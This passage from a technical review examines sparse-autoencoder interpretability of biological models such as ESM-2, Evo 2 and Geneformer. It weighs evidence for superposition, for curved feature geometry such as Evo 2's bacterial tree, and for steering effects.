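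Wesp and colleagues also report that ten features recover 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance on anatomical classification. The full embedding has a ROC-AUC of 0.907, so ten features reach about 0.80. But guessing would score 0.5, which is already 55% of the full embedding's score. Measured from chance, the ten features recover about 73% of the full embedding's improvement. That is still a lot for ten numbers, and much stronger evidence of learned structure than the reconstruction score. Kim and colleagues' finding that 30 features account for 80% of the variance would need a random-weight comparison to be good evidence of what Virchow2 has learned.

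## Do these models store more features than they have dimensions?

Most of the dictionaries described so far have more features than their model has dimensions, but only because researchers chose to make them that large. Their size doesn't show whether the models themselves store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. There are good theoretical reasons to expect superposition in biological models. But researchers usually cite a comparison between dictionary features and single neurons as evidence, and that comparison could look much the same in a model without superposition.

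### The argument from neurons

Simon and Zou make the argument explicitly for the smallest ESM-2. At most 46 neurons in any layer match a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with up to 2,548 dictionary features. The neurons cover 15 distinct concepts and the features 143. Simon and Zou call this gap strong evidence that protein models store information in superposition. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

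1. ESM-2 has readable features for many biological concepts.
2. Few single neurons match any of these concepts.
3. So the model spreads each feature over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features.
4. A model shares its neurons like this because it has more features than neurons.

The scores against Swiss-Prot support the first premise well. The comparison with neurons is weaker than it looks, partly because the test was harder for neurons. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1, then counted it as active above one of five cut-offs (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8). Unlike an SAE feature, a neuron in their sense can be negative. If it ranges from −4 to 4, those cut-offs correspond to −4, −2.8, 0, 0.8 and 2.4. A neuron that signals a zinc finger by dropping to −3 would then count as active only at the lowest cut-off, where it is also active for practically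 everything else, so it can't match the zinc finger annotation. A dictionary can avoid this problem by giving each end of the axis its own feature. Simon and Zou also picked the best of 20 dictionaries for each layer, but had only one set of neurons per layer to test.

The more serious problem is that features can share neurons without outnumbering them, and the published counts don't show that ESM-2 has more features than neurons.

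### What the counts amount to

The dictionary had 32 times as many candidates as there were neurons. It produced 55 times as many matches, but the share of its candidates that matched was only 1.7 times the share of neurons that did.

| | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matches in the best layer | 46 | 2,548 |
| Share of candidates | 14% | 25% |
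| Distinct concepts | 15 | 143 |
| Distinct concepts per dimension | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The share is also an imperfect measure, because adding useless directions to a good dictionary would lower it. Superposition depends on how many distinct things the model represents, and in 320 dimensions, each of the 143 concepts could have a direction at right angles to all the others. The number for a single layer may be even lower, because Simon and Zou's appendix lists concepts that match a feature in any of the six layers.

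This test could hardly have shown anything else. The list has 433 concepts, so even if every concept had its own feature, there would be only a third more features than the model has dimensions. Parsan, Yang and Yang's list of 476 concepts was too short to show superposition in the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, which has 2,560 dimensions.

ESM-2 would need superposition to store all 2,548 matches as separate features, about eight per dimension, but not if the matches are fragments of 143 concepts. Whether the matches are evidence of superposition therefore depends on how many of them result from feature splitting. For example, Simon and Zou's three kinase features fire on different parts of the binding site. ESM-2 might have three separate features there, or it might represent only "kinase" and "position in the binding site", with each SAE feature corresponding to a combination of the two.

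*RumiFold* shows that the number of labelled features can differ greatly from the number of distinct concepts they cover. It trained one dictionary on the ESMC vectors that the system takes as input, and another on the system's internal state after training on the Gene Ontology. It labelled 21.3% of the live features in the ESMC dictionary (up to 3,490 of 16,384), but these covered only 61 of 389 concepts for domains, motifs, binding sites and active sites. In the other dictionary, it labelled only 13.7% of live features (up to 2,245), but these covered 118 concepts.

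Most of the labelled ESMC features detect protein families, which the 389 concepts leave out. If these features detected more than 2,560 different families, they would represent more concepts than the model has dimensions. The published coverage figures don't include families, so this remains possible and worth checking.

Even that count should include only concepts that can vary independently, because combinations of features can look like extra features. Smith's imagined model has three directions for colour and three for shape, all at right angles. A detector that adds up the "red" and "square" directions gives 2 for a red square and at most 1 for anything else, so a cut-off at 1.5 identifies red squares perfectly. Nine such detectors, one for each pair of colour and shape, and the six original features make 15 readable concepts in six dimensions, with no superposition. Swiss-Prot has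 many labels for combinations like these, such as a binding site that occurs only in one family.

The features that match nothing in Swiss-Prot might bring the number of distinct features above the number of dimensions, since Claude could describe many of them well enough to predict their activity. But two differently worded descriptions can describe the same thing. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention a test for "descriptive collision", which checks whether one feature's description also fits unrelated features. Applying it to Simon and Zou's 1,200 described features would give a better estimate of how many distinct ones there are.

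### A rotation gives the same result

Simon and Zou's neurons are coordinates of the residual stream. Later layers multiply the stream by matrices, so apart from some details of normalisation, we could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that makes exactly the same predictions. We therefore have no particular reason to expect the original coordinates to line up with features. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by the angles between feature directions and not by what neurons respond to.

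Suppose a model has two dimensions and two features, "binds zinc" and "is in a helix", each with its own coordinate. We then rotate the space by 45 degrees.

| Residue | Coordinates before | Coordinates after |
|---|---|---|
| Binds zinc only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| In a helix only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

After the rotation, no cut-off on either coordinate separates the residues that bind zinc from the rest. The first coordinate is 0 for residues with both features and for those with neither, and the second is 0.71 for residues with only one feature, whichever it is. The rotation loses no information, because the zinc direction, now (0.71, 0.71), is still at right angles to the helix direction, now (−0.71, 0.71). The dot product with the zinc direction is still 1 for every residue that binds zinc and 0 for every other. If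 an SAE found both directions, a researcher would report two interpretable features and no interpretable neurons, even though the model has as many dimensions as features.

With more dimensions, a rotation makes features much harder to detect in single coordinates. Suppose a model has 320 features in 320 dimensions, with directions at right angles to each other but randomly rotated relative to the coordinates, and 16 of them are active at strength 1 on a typical residue. Each active feature changes any one coordinate by about 1/√320, or 0.056, while the other 15 together move it by about 0.22 in either direction. We could read a feature perfectly along its own direction and still barely detect it in any single coordinate. We would therefore expect few neurons to match features in this model, even though it has no superposition.

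Researchers could check for this by rotating ESM-2's 320 coordinates at random and scoring the new axes against Swiss-Prot. If about 46 of the new axes matched, the original coordinates would be no more meaningful than arbitrary directions. Shi and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in which 82% of random directions and 80% of real coordinates received a confident description.

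Kendiukhov's case for "massive superposition" in Geneformer has the same weakness. It relies on 99.8% of features aligning with none of the leading SVD axes, but those axes are the directions of greatest variation, which needn't match the model's features. If two features at right angles are equally variable and tend to occur together, the first axis lies halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. With three such features, the cosine falls to 0.58.

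Kendiukhov also concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70. But this total combines dictionaries for 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. The ratio within a layer is at most 4, the expansion factor that Kendiukhov chose.

### What would distinguish superposition from a rotation

The most obvious missing baseline is a method that finds only as many directions as there are dimensions. This could be a search for the best set of 320 directions at right angles, or independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the strengths are as independent as possible. In the zinc and helix example, independent component analysis could undo the rotation if the two features occurred independently. If 320 components from ESM-2 matched nearly all of the 143 concepts, the neuron comparison would have revealed a rotation.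 The case for superposition would be much stronger if they matched far fewer concepts than 320 dictionary features did.

Shi and colleagues similarly define the "superposition benefit" as the reduction in error compared with the best representation of the same width that uses only directions at right angles. Their example of two features stored with opposite signs in one dimension shows why a model might learn to share dimensions. Suppose each feature is either present, with probability p, or absent. Storing only one and always treating the other as absent gives an expected squared error of p, while storing both and reading them with a ReLU gives 2p². For features present on 1% of inputs, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. For features present more than half the time, sharing it this way increases the error.

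Most Swiss-Prot concepts apply to a small fraction of residues, so protein models should often be in the first situation. This is probably the best reason to expect them to use superposition, but it doesn't replace a measurement.

Interference offers another test. Overlap between the directions in a dictionary proves little, because any 10,240 directions in 320 dimensions must have a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.055. Better evidence would be confusion between two features specifically because their directions overlap. Stevinson and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that small input changes could cause misclassifications in a synthetic task by exploiting overlaps between the directions for different classes. When they made the model wide enough to give every class a direction at right angles to the rest, all 1,000 attempts failed. ESM-2 comes in several widths,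 so researchers could test whether confusion between unrelated concepts also declines as width increases, though wider versions differ in other ways too.

A direct count of features would also settle the question if it met Shi and colleagues' conditions. They define "packing degree" as the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means the model stores more readable features than it has dimensions. They found no published packing degree for any trained network in their survey, so the question remains open for language models too.

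Even if a model does use superposition, an SAE might miscount its features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified SAE that uses the same weights to encode and decode and has no biases or L1 penalty. They showed that it generally fails to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions, with the second and third pointing in opposite directions. Their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the third feature disappears. A dictionary can therefore undercount features that interfere with one another, as well as overcount features that it splits.

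Experiments with known features show that some kinds of SAE recover far more of them than others. Shi and colleagues describe synthetic data with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the directions, while a TopK SAE in the same setting recovered 99.9% of all the directions. The Evo 2 dictionary also uses BatchTopK, so its 32,768 features are a poor basis for estimating how many features Evo 2 has.

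### What the untrained controls rule out

Simon and Zou's control with shuffled weights shows that the concept features depend on what ESM-2 has learned. They shuffled the values within each weight matrix and bias, then trained and scored new SAEs, trying six settings per layer instead of 20. None of the resulting features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched individual types of amino acid. The protein sequences and the SAE's sparsity rule alone therefore cannot explain the 2,548 matches.

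But shuffling destroys learned features whether they overlap or are at right angles, so this control provides no evidence for superposition. The amino acid features also suggest that counting dictionary features can overstate how many features a model stores. With 20 standard amino acids and six layers, there are only 120 combinations, so hundreds of features must include more than one for the same amino acid in the same layer. The SAE therefore splits even these simple categories into multiple features when the model has learned nothing.

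*RumiFold*'s control replaces the trained dictionary with an untrained one but keeps the same protein model. The trained dictionary had 13.7% of its features labelled, compared with 1.1% for the untrained one, which suggests that training the dictionary finds biologically meaningful directions that random ones miss. However, the developers label a feature only if it predicts its concept better than the untrained dictionary does, so the untrained dictionary's figure is low partly because of this rule. The comparison also can't show how much of the structure comes from training the protein model. That would require a randomised model, as in Simon and Zou's control.

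Models trained on board games allow a similar test, because researchers know the state of the board. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries for a chess model scored 0.48 on how well single features identify properties of the board. Dictionaries from the same model with random weights scored 0.11, and linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98. The dictionaries captured something the model learned but missed much of what a probe could recover. Here too, the score measures whether information is available along a direction, not whether features outnumber dimensions.

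Automated interpretability scores from language models are less reassuring. Lamsiyah and colleagues review an experiment in which Heap and colleagues compared trained transformers with randomised ones. The dictionaries received similar overall scores in several settings, so the scores did not reliably separate what a model had learned from structure present without training. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs kept near their random starting values scored about 0.87 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

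Similar problems could affect the descriptions of protein features. The median correlation of 0.72 for Claude's predictions would be easier to interpret next to a score for the shuffled ESM-2. Even a large gap between the two scores would only show that the features depend on training, not that there are more independent features than dimensions.

### Have researchers been testing the wrong neurons?

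The hidden units of a feed-forward network (MLP) provide a fairer test of whether features line up with neurons than the residual stream does. We could rotate the stream's coordinates freely without changing what the model computes, but we can't do this with the hidden units because each passes through a nonlinear function.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units the model needed to make verbs agree with their subjects, for example to prefer "have" to "has" after "the secretaries near the cars". They tested each set by fixing all other units of the same kind at their average activations and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's outputs as neurons, but these have the same arbitrary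 axes as the residual stream. The sets of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than the sets of outputs.

Arora and colleagues then closed the remaining gap with SAE features by changing how they ranked the units by importance. About 200 hidden units were enough to preserve nearly all of the behaviour. In this experiment, much of the apparent advantage of dictionaries had come from comparing them with the wrong neurons. However, the result concerns how many units a task needs, and a unit that is important for one task can still have more than one meaning.

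If each hidden unit contributed only one concept at a time, uninterpretable neurons would be weaker evidence that a model must spread its features across neurons. Some superposition would still be possible, since a unit could contribute different concepts on different inputs.

Readable hidden units would not rule out superposition in the residual stream either. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units per layer but only 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream. If every hidden unit represented a different feature and wrote to the stream in its own direction, a single layer would write 3.5 features per dimension, so their directions would have to overlap. If later layers could still recover the features separately, the stream would hold them in superposition even though each hidden unit represented only one.

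A transformer that forecasts time series may be a counterexample outside language. According to Shi and colleagues, Yıldırım trained dictionaries on its hidden units and found that large parts of the dictionaries stayed inactive. Widening the dictionary changed forecasting performance by only 0.214% on average, and changing the dominant features barely affected the forecasts. Yıldırım concluded that the model did not need superposition to forecast well. The study covers only one model at one location, but it suggests that results from language models may not apply to every domain.

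Simon and Zou did not score ESM-2's hidden units, and Le and colleagues' pathology comparison used the dimensions of PLUTO's final embedding, so we can't tell from either comparison whether hidden units in those models have clear meanings. The smallest ESM-2 has 1,280 hidden units per layer, four for every dimension of its residual stream. Researchers could score them against the same 433 concepts without training anything new.

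If many more than 15 concepts had a matching hidden unit, the poor result for Simon and Zou's neurons would probably be due to the choice of axes. If few did, but a dictionary trained on those same hidden units still matched many concepts, ESM-2 would more likely be spreading its features across units. To show superposition in the stream, researchers would also need to find more than 320 independent features there that a single decoder could recover.

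## Are the features straight lines or pieces of curved shapes?

Counting features assumes that each direction in a dictionary represents something separate. That assumption fails if the model arranges a property along a curve, as with the circle of dates that took up 32 directions. The best-known curved shape in a biological model is an evolutionary tree of bacteria in Evo 2. An independent replication found a much weaker version of the tree, and simple DNA statistics might explain part of it.

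Engels, Michaud and colleagues raised the problem for language models in 2024, using the days of the week and the months of the year, which these models arrange in circles. A circle can keep all neighbouring days together, but a line has to put one pair, such as Sunday and Monday, at opposite ends. Yao and colleagues note that the model uses the circle in its computation and that no single direction can describe it.

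### A tree of bacteria in Evo 2

*Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (Pearce et al., Goodfire, August 2025) compared Evo 2's activations for more than 2,400 species of bacteria with the species' positions in the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB). The GTDB is a reference tree in which the path length between two species measures how far they have diverged.

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), a replication by Jake Yukich and a collaborator, describes how Pearce and colleagues represented each species as one vector of 4,096 numbers. For each species, they sampled regions of 4,000 bases that together covered about 5% of the genome. They averaged the layer 24 activations over the last 2,000 bases of each region, so that the model always had some earlier context, and then averaged over the regions.

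Pearce and colleagues then measured distances in two ways. The first allows for a curved surface. Two points at opposite ends of a half circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the curve. To approximate the distance along the curve, they linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours by angle and found the shortest path through the links. These path lengths had a correlation of 0.78 with evolutionary distance.

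The second method looked for a flat space instead. Pearce and colleagues trained a linear map from the 4,096 dimensions down to 10 so that the angles between species predicted their evolutionary distances. They tested the map on about a fifth of the species, held out as whole clades (an ancestor and all its descendants) to keep close relatives of the test species out of the training data. The correlation between angle and evolutionary distance rose to 0.98.

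Ancestry can't be an amount along a single direction, because three bacteria whose lineages split at the same moment are equally far from one another, and three points on a line can't be. A plane can hold three equidistant points, and a 10-dimensional space can hold 11. The subspace is still linear in the broader sense that Yao and colleagues allow, because it can be extracted with a fixed matrix.

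Even a tree could be made of ordinary one-dimensional features, one for each branch. Suppose A and B are sister species, C and D are sister species, and every branch has length 1. The path from A to B has length 2, and the path from A to C has length 4. We give each of the six branches its own direction, at right angles to the others, and represent each species as the sum of the two branches that lead to it. A and B share one of their two branches, so their cosine is 0.5. A and C share none, so their cosine is 0. Subtracting each cosine from 1 gives distances of 0.5 and 1, which are proportional to the path lengths.

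An exact version of this scheme needs about 2,400 dimensions for 2,400 species. Ten dimensions can only approximate it, and the directions for so many branches would overlap too much to be read individually. This favours treating the whole subspace as a single feature. However, the map only shows that ten dimensions are enough to predict distances. Evo 2 could still have separate directions for individual clades elsewhere among its 4,096 dimensions, and a dictionary might find them.

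### How well the tree holds up

Yukich and the collaborator had four and a half days and one GPU. They used 2,458 species, about 2.3% of those in the GTDB tree.

| Measure of distance | Correlation | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | Spearman | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through 27 neighbours | Pearson | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle in a flat 10-dimensional subspace | Pearson | 0.98 | 0.504 |

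They concluded that the tree is present but that their numbers are weaker. Their correlation of 0.504 accounts for 25% of the variation in evolutionary distance, while a correlation of 0.98 accounts for 96%. They also measured the flat subspace on the species they had trained it on, which normally makes a result look stronger.

The replicators' main explanation is their choice of species. They used whichever species were in three files of Evo 2's training data, while Goodfire may have sampled the phylogenetic tree more evenly. Uneven sampling could leave sparse regions where a species' 27 nearest neighbours aren't close relatives. A smaller early run produced a somewhat cleaner plot, which fits this explanation. Goodfire's post also left out details such as the training settings for the linear map, so the replicators had to guess them.

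A poor neighbour graph can't fully explain the difference, because cosine distance doesn't use the graph and shows the widest gap of the three. The difference must already exist in the vectors or in the set of species. One possible cause is the amount of DNA used for each vector. The replication reports both 5% coverage and five samples per genome, but five regions of 4,000 bases are only 0.5% of a typical bacterial genome of 4 million bases. If the smaller figure is right, each species' average would be much noisier than Goodfire's.

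The numbers are also weak evidence of curvature, even in Goodfire's version. The Spearman correlation depends only on whether two measures put the pairs in the same order, and plain cosine distance already does well on it. The Pearson correlation measures how close their relationship is to linear. Comparing 0.80 on one with 0.78 on the other doesn't show how much following the curve improved the match.

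### Ancestry or DNA composition?

Distances between Evo 2's vectors could follow the tree even if the model had no representation of ancestry. Species differ in the share of their DNA made up of G and C, in which three-letter codons they prefer and in how often each short sequence occurs. Close relatives tend to have similar values because they inherited them, and almost any inherited property will track the tree to some extent. Arcadia Science (2025) points out that species are not independent data points, because a species' traits depend on its history. The roughly 3 million pairs in a sample of this size therefore contain far less evidence than 3 million independent pairs would.

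Averaging over many regions makes this problem harder to avoid because it removes what is specific to one gene and keeps what is common to the genome, including its composition. Goodfire similarly avoided plain averaging in a later project on disease-causing variants because averaging blurs features across positions. In the original study, Goodfire tried to separate ancestry from sequence similarity, but two genomes can have similar composition without similar sequences at any particular place.

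The bend in the relationship may also come from the DNA. As two sequences diverge, new mutations increasingly hit bases that have already changed, so a count of differences would flatten out with evolutionary distance even without a neural network. In the simplest standard model of this process, two sequences differ at 55% of their bases when one substitution per base separates them, and at only 70% when two do.

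As a direct control, researchers could replace each species' activation with its frequencies of the 4,096 possible six-base sequences, train the same 10-dimensional map and test it on the same held-out clades. Evo 2's activations also have 4,096 dimensions, so the map's input size would not change. If the score were near 0.98, we could learn little about Evo 2 from the tree. A much lower score would resolve most of this objection.

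Labels in the training data may also have helped Evo 2 learn the tree, which people often say it worked out from DNA alone. According to the replication, part of the training data carries labels with each organism's lineage, repeated every 131,000 bases. The labels name groups but don't give branch lengths, so they can't account for the full pattern of distances. The model could still have learned from them which sequences belong together.

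Reconstructing the tree would be a stricter test than matching distances. Most pairs of species in a broad sample are distant relatives, so a map could reach a high correlation if it got the oldest splits right, even if the recent ones were wrong. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* applies this stricter kind of test to protein language models. Existing models consistently failed to recover the evolutionary structure, even though they predicted hidden amino acids well. Phyla, a model trained directly on 3,000 evolutionary trees, beat the next best model by 13% at tree reconstruction. Evo 2 is a different kind of model, but the result shows that good sequence prediction doesn't guarantee a usable tree.

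A second genome model seems to share Evo 2's geometry. *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* (Wu, 2026) presents GenomeOcean, a 4-billion-parameter transformer trained on DNA from environmental samples. Its embeddings occupy few dimensions, and a linear map closely matches them to Evo 2's, so a flat subspace for ancestry in one model should have a counterpart in the other. This makes it less likely that the subspace is an accident of Evo 2's training, but it doesn't rule out that it reflects composition, which both models could learn from the same kind of data.

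### Alzheimer's biomarkers and developing blood cells

Another biological example comes from an epigenomic model, which reads chemical marks on DNA that affect gene activity. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, citing Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that a previously unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers appeared in such a model as a clean curve. The essay gives no measure of how well a curve fits compared with a straight line, so the example doesn't establish which is the better description. Another Goodfire paper cites the same work as a success for SAEs. Both accounts can be true, since features that each cover part of a curve may still point to useful biomarkers.

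Kendiukhov, who also made the atlas of Geneformer and scGPT features, used AI agents to search scGPT's 96 attention heads for geometric structure, testing many hypotheses about what the structure might represent. The best result was a shape of about 8 to 10 dimensions that follows the development of blood cells. Stem cells lie at one end, and mature types such as T cells, B cells and monocytes lie on separate branches. A search this wide will find some patterns by chance, but this shape also appeared in two other collections of cells, one of them with the extracted heads left unchanged.

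Kendiukhov turned the shape into a separate tool and compared it with standard methods. The tool was the best at ordering cells by how far they had developed. But raw gene activity, or a method based on it, did better on some measures of cell type, so part of the geometry is already present in the input data. Similarly, part of Evo 2's tree may come from DNA composition.

The scGPT result also fits a linear reading better than the word "manifold" suggests. Kendiukhov compressed the tool with singular value decomposition, a linear method, and kept 64 components. When he removed components one at a time, four accounted for 66% of the loss in performance, and these four corresponded to recognisable gene programmes in blood cells. The cells may lie on a branching shape, but most of the tool's performance depends on a few directions.

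### What an SAE does to a curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when researchers apply an SAE to a model that contains curved shapes. It treats an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few shapes relevant to the input. If every shape is a straight ray, the activation is a sum of directions, as an SAE assumes.

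The circle of dates shows two of the possible outcomes. Bhalla and colleagues would call the 32-direction solution shattering. An SAE can also represent the circle with three directions, 120 degrees apart, with at most two active at a time. A date halfway between two directions has a strength of 1 on each, and their sum lies exactly on the circle. This is close to what Bhalla and colleagues call compact capture, in which the same small group of features spans the space containing the shape and represents every point on it.

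An L1 penalty works against compact capture, even though it is the tidier solution. With three directions, the strengths add up to 1.65 on average over the year, even when the codes are chosen to minimize that sum. With 32 directions they add up to 1.00, with a squared error of 0.003. The shattered version therefore has a lower loss whenever the penalty's weight λ is above about 0.005. The penalty depends on the total strength and not on the number of directions in the dictionary, so training can lower the loss by cutting the curve into pieces as long as the dictionary has spare room.

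In the third outcome, dilution, more features are active than are needed to represent the shape. They overlap, some are redundant, and no small group of them represents all of it.

To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices, Möbius strips and straight segments, placed in 128 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and varied k, the number of features active at once. At low k the SAEs shattered the shapes, and at high k they diluted them. Small groups of features captured the shapes best at around k = 4. The best k depends on how many shapes each activation combines and how many dimensions each shape occupies, and nobody knows either number for a real model.

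They also proved that good reconstruction guarantees capture under certain conditions. For a shape that occupies k dimensions, the dictionary must contain k directions that span the shape's space, and no two of the dictionary's directions may have a cosine of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a 10-dimensional shape like Evo 2's tree, the limit is 0.053. Simon and Zou's dictionary for the smallest ESM-2 can't meet it, because at least one pair of its directions must have a cosine of at least 0.055. The theorem also assumes an ideal way of choosing the code, which a trained encoder only approximates. When these conditions fail, a dictionary may still capture the shape compactly, but low reconstruction error isn't evidence that it does.

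Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in a real model. They trained five kinds of SAE, including L1, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how many features it took to rebuild the shapes for concepts such as colour, temperature and the days of the week. Reconstruction kept improving as they used more features, well past the number of dimensions each shape occupies. For the concept of calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that followed the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that followed the decade. I don't think this is obviously a bad description of a year, since people also write years as a decade followed by a last digit.

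Other cases are clearly worse. In a language model, Goodfire found a shape that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 SAE features that rebuild it have automatic labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the token "Horde" and words related to absorption. Many of the labels may correctly describe where a feature fires, but none is about rhyme.

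Some protein features, such as Simon and Zou's three kinase features or Adams and colleagues' several helix features, could be pieces of curved shapes. Swiss-Prot labels wouldn't show this, because the database names parts of proteins and has no entries for positions along a continuum.

### Grouping features by when they fire

If an SAE has split a shape across several features, researchers can try to group those features back together. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary features by the angles between their directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they fire. They argue that angles are a poor guide because the features that capture a shape may have directions at right angles to each other, and features for different parts of a curve may point in quite different directions.

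They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i fires on an input and −1 if it doesn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists first used for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each feature fires overall. Each Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two features are linked after accounting for everything else in the model, and negative links matter as much as positive ones. Two features therefore don't get a strong link just because both fire often.

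| Outcome | How features share the shape | Links between them |
|---|---|---|
| Shattering | Each covers its own small region | Strongly negative, because one firing rules out the others |
| Compact capture | A small group covers all of it | Mostly positive |
| Dilution | Many features cover overlapping regions | A mixture of positive and negative |

Bhalla and colleagues ran a small check on nine features, the top three for each of three known shapes (colours, days and temperature). The Ising links separated the three groups clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one feature fires given that another does. Cosines between directions and correlations between strengths did not separate them clearly. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new shape for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues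 still regard regrouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the links.

Their method would be worth trying on biological dictionaries, where researchers have so far looked mainly for groups of features that fire together, as Kendiukhov did in Geneformer. Looking for such groups would reveal a captured shape and perhaps a diluted one, but not a shattered one, because its pieces almost never fire together.

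The cell cycle would make a good test case because it is a true cycle with known stages, and Kendiukhov's atlas already contains a feature for genes that are active when a cell prepares to divide. If Geneformer represents the cycle as a circle, averaging each feature over a cell's genes should reveal other features that peak one after another at later stages. A similar test could be done on a smaller scale with alpha helices in proteins. A helix completes a turn about every 3.6 amino acids, so the direction each amino acid faces is also a position on a circle.

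### Is this still linear representation?

Goodfire argues that networks do not represent everything as straight lines. *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists dozens of studies and calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". Bhalla and colleagues, most of them also at Goodfire, are more careful. They write that their use of "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", and they leave open whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

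The geometric picture departs only partly from the linear representation hypothesis. In *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam calls it a generalisation of the hypothesis. Balsam thinks it remains essentially true that a model can read its features with linear operations. But Balsam rejects the idea that a model holds a collection of unrelated directions, each with its own concept and a measure of how strongly that concept applies, and instead proposes a sparse mixture of subspaces, such as one for days of the week inside a broader one for calendar time. Goodfire also acknowledges in its essay that "linear" has several definitions and that some of them allow curved geometry.

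Linear methods also remain useful in practice. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* still recommends SAEs for breaking down activations, provided that people keep the method's limits in mind. The company's classifier for disease-causing variants is a lightweight model that uses Evo 2's embeddings unchanged. It isn't purely linear, because it also uses how pairs of features vary together, but building it didn't require mapping a curved surface.

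All of these results are consistent with the reading claim. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction, is in doubt, and the clearest evidence against it still comes from the circles in language models. The evidence from biology is weaker. Evo 2's tree needs more than one dimension, but DNA composition may explain much of it, and a flat space fits it better than a curved one. Goodfire produced the tree, the Alzheimer's curve and most of the theory about what SAEs do to shapes, and it sells tools for this kind of analysis, so replications by other groups would be especially valuable.

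Pearce and colleagues used the known tree to find the subspace, so a method that finds such subspaces without labels would give stronger evidence. Balsam describes one candidate, the block-sparse featurizer, which works like an SAE except that each dictionary entry has a small vector of strengths instead of a single number. In image models, it has found features such as a rabbit whose ears and face occupy different parts of the same small subspace. Balsam suggests judging such methods by whether they recover known structures, and the tree in Evo 2 could be one such test.

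## Does moving along a feature's direction change what the model does?

A model can represent a feature as a direction without using it to make predictions. A successful probe can't rule this out, so researchers have to change an activation and see whether the output changes. Most published experiments of this kind on biological models have had some success, but they tend to be small, and some pushed activations far outside their normal range.

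### Readable and used

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for whether a residue is in a helix and one for whether the protein comes from a bacterium, and the next layer's output is twice the first coordinate. A linear probe can read both properties perfectly, but only changing the first coordinate changes the output.

In real models, a feature's activations can be a poor predictor of what steering along its direction does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a coefficient estimated from feature activations in four language models with the measured effects of steering. Among the features with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the steering effect. It also had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of task-feature pairs, depending on the model, where 50% is no better than chance.

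Successful steering isn't conclusive either, because artificially changing the activations can trigger behaviour that never occurs on real inputs. It is better evidence if the effect grows with the size of the change, if changes of the same size in random directions have little effect, and if the activations stay within their usual range.

### The procedure

To steer with an SAE, researchers run the model up to the chosen layer and encode the activation x. They change one feature's strength from zᵢ to a new value v, decode the result, add back the original reconstruction error and run the remaining layers. Without that error term, the output would also change because of whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Since the decoder only adds up directions, the whole calculation reduces to

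x′ = x + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ

Steering moves the model's activations along the decoder's direction dᵢ, not along the encoder's weights. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as the part that detects a feature and the decoder as the part that generates it.

### Glycine at every third position

Collagen contains long repeats of the form GXX, with glycine (G) at every third position and other amino acids in between. Simon and Zou found three features in the smallest ESM-2 that activate on these glycines. They gave the model the sequence MGPP_PP, with the fifth residue hidden, and raised the three features only on the glycine in position 2. The predicted probability of glycine rose both there and at the hidden position, three places later.

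For comparison, raising three features that fire on glycine in general affected only the position where they were raised. Both results held in a second sequence, MGEK_DK, where the general glycine features slightly lowered the probability at the hidden position. In a longer sequence with several hidden positions spaced three apart, the effect of the periodic features faded by about the fifth hidden position.

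Simon and Zou did not change the activations at the hidden positions, so the effect must have reached them through attention in later layers. Those layers therefore respond to the pushed directions as the features' firing pattern suggests. A direction that represented only glycine would not explain why the effect appears three positions later. This is some of the clearest evidence that a protein model uses a dictionary feature.

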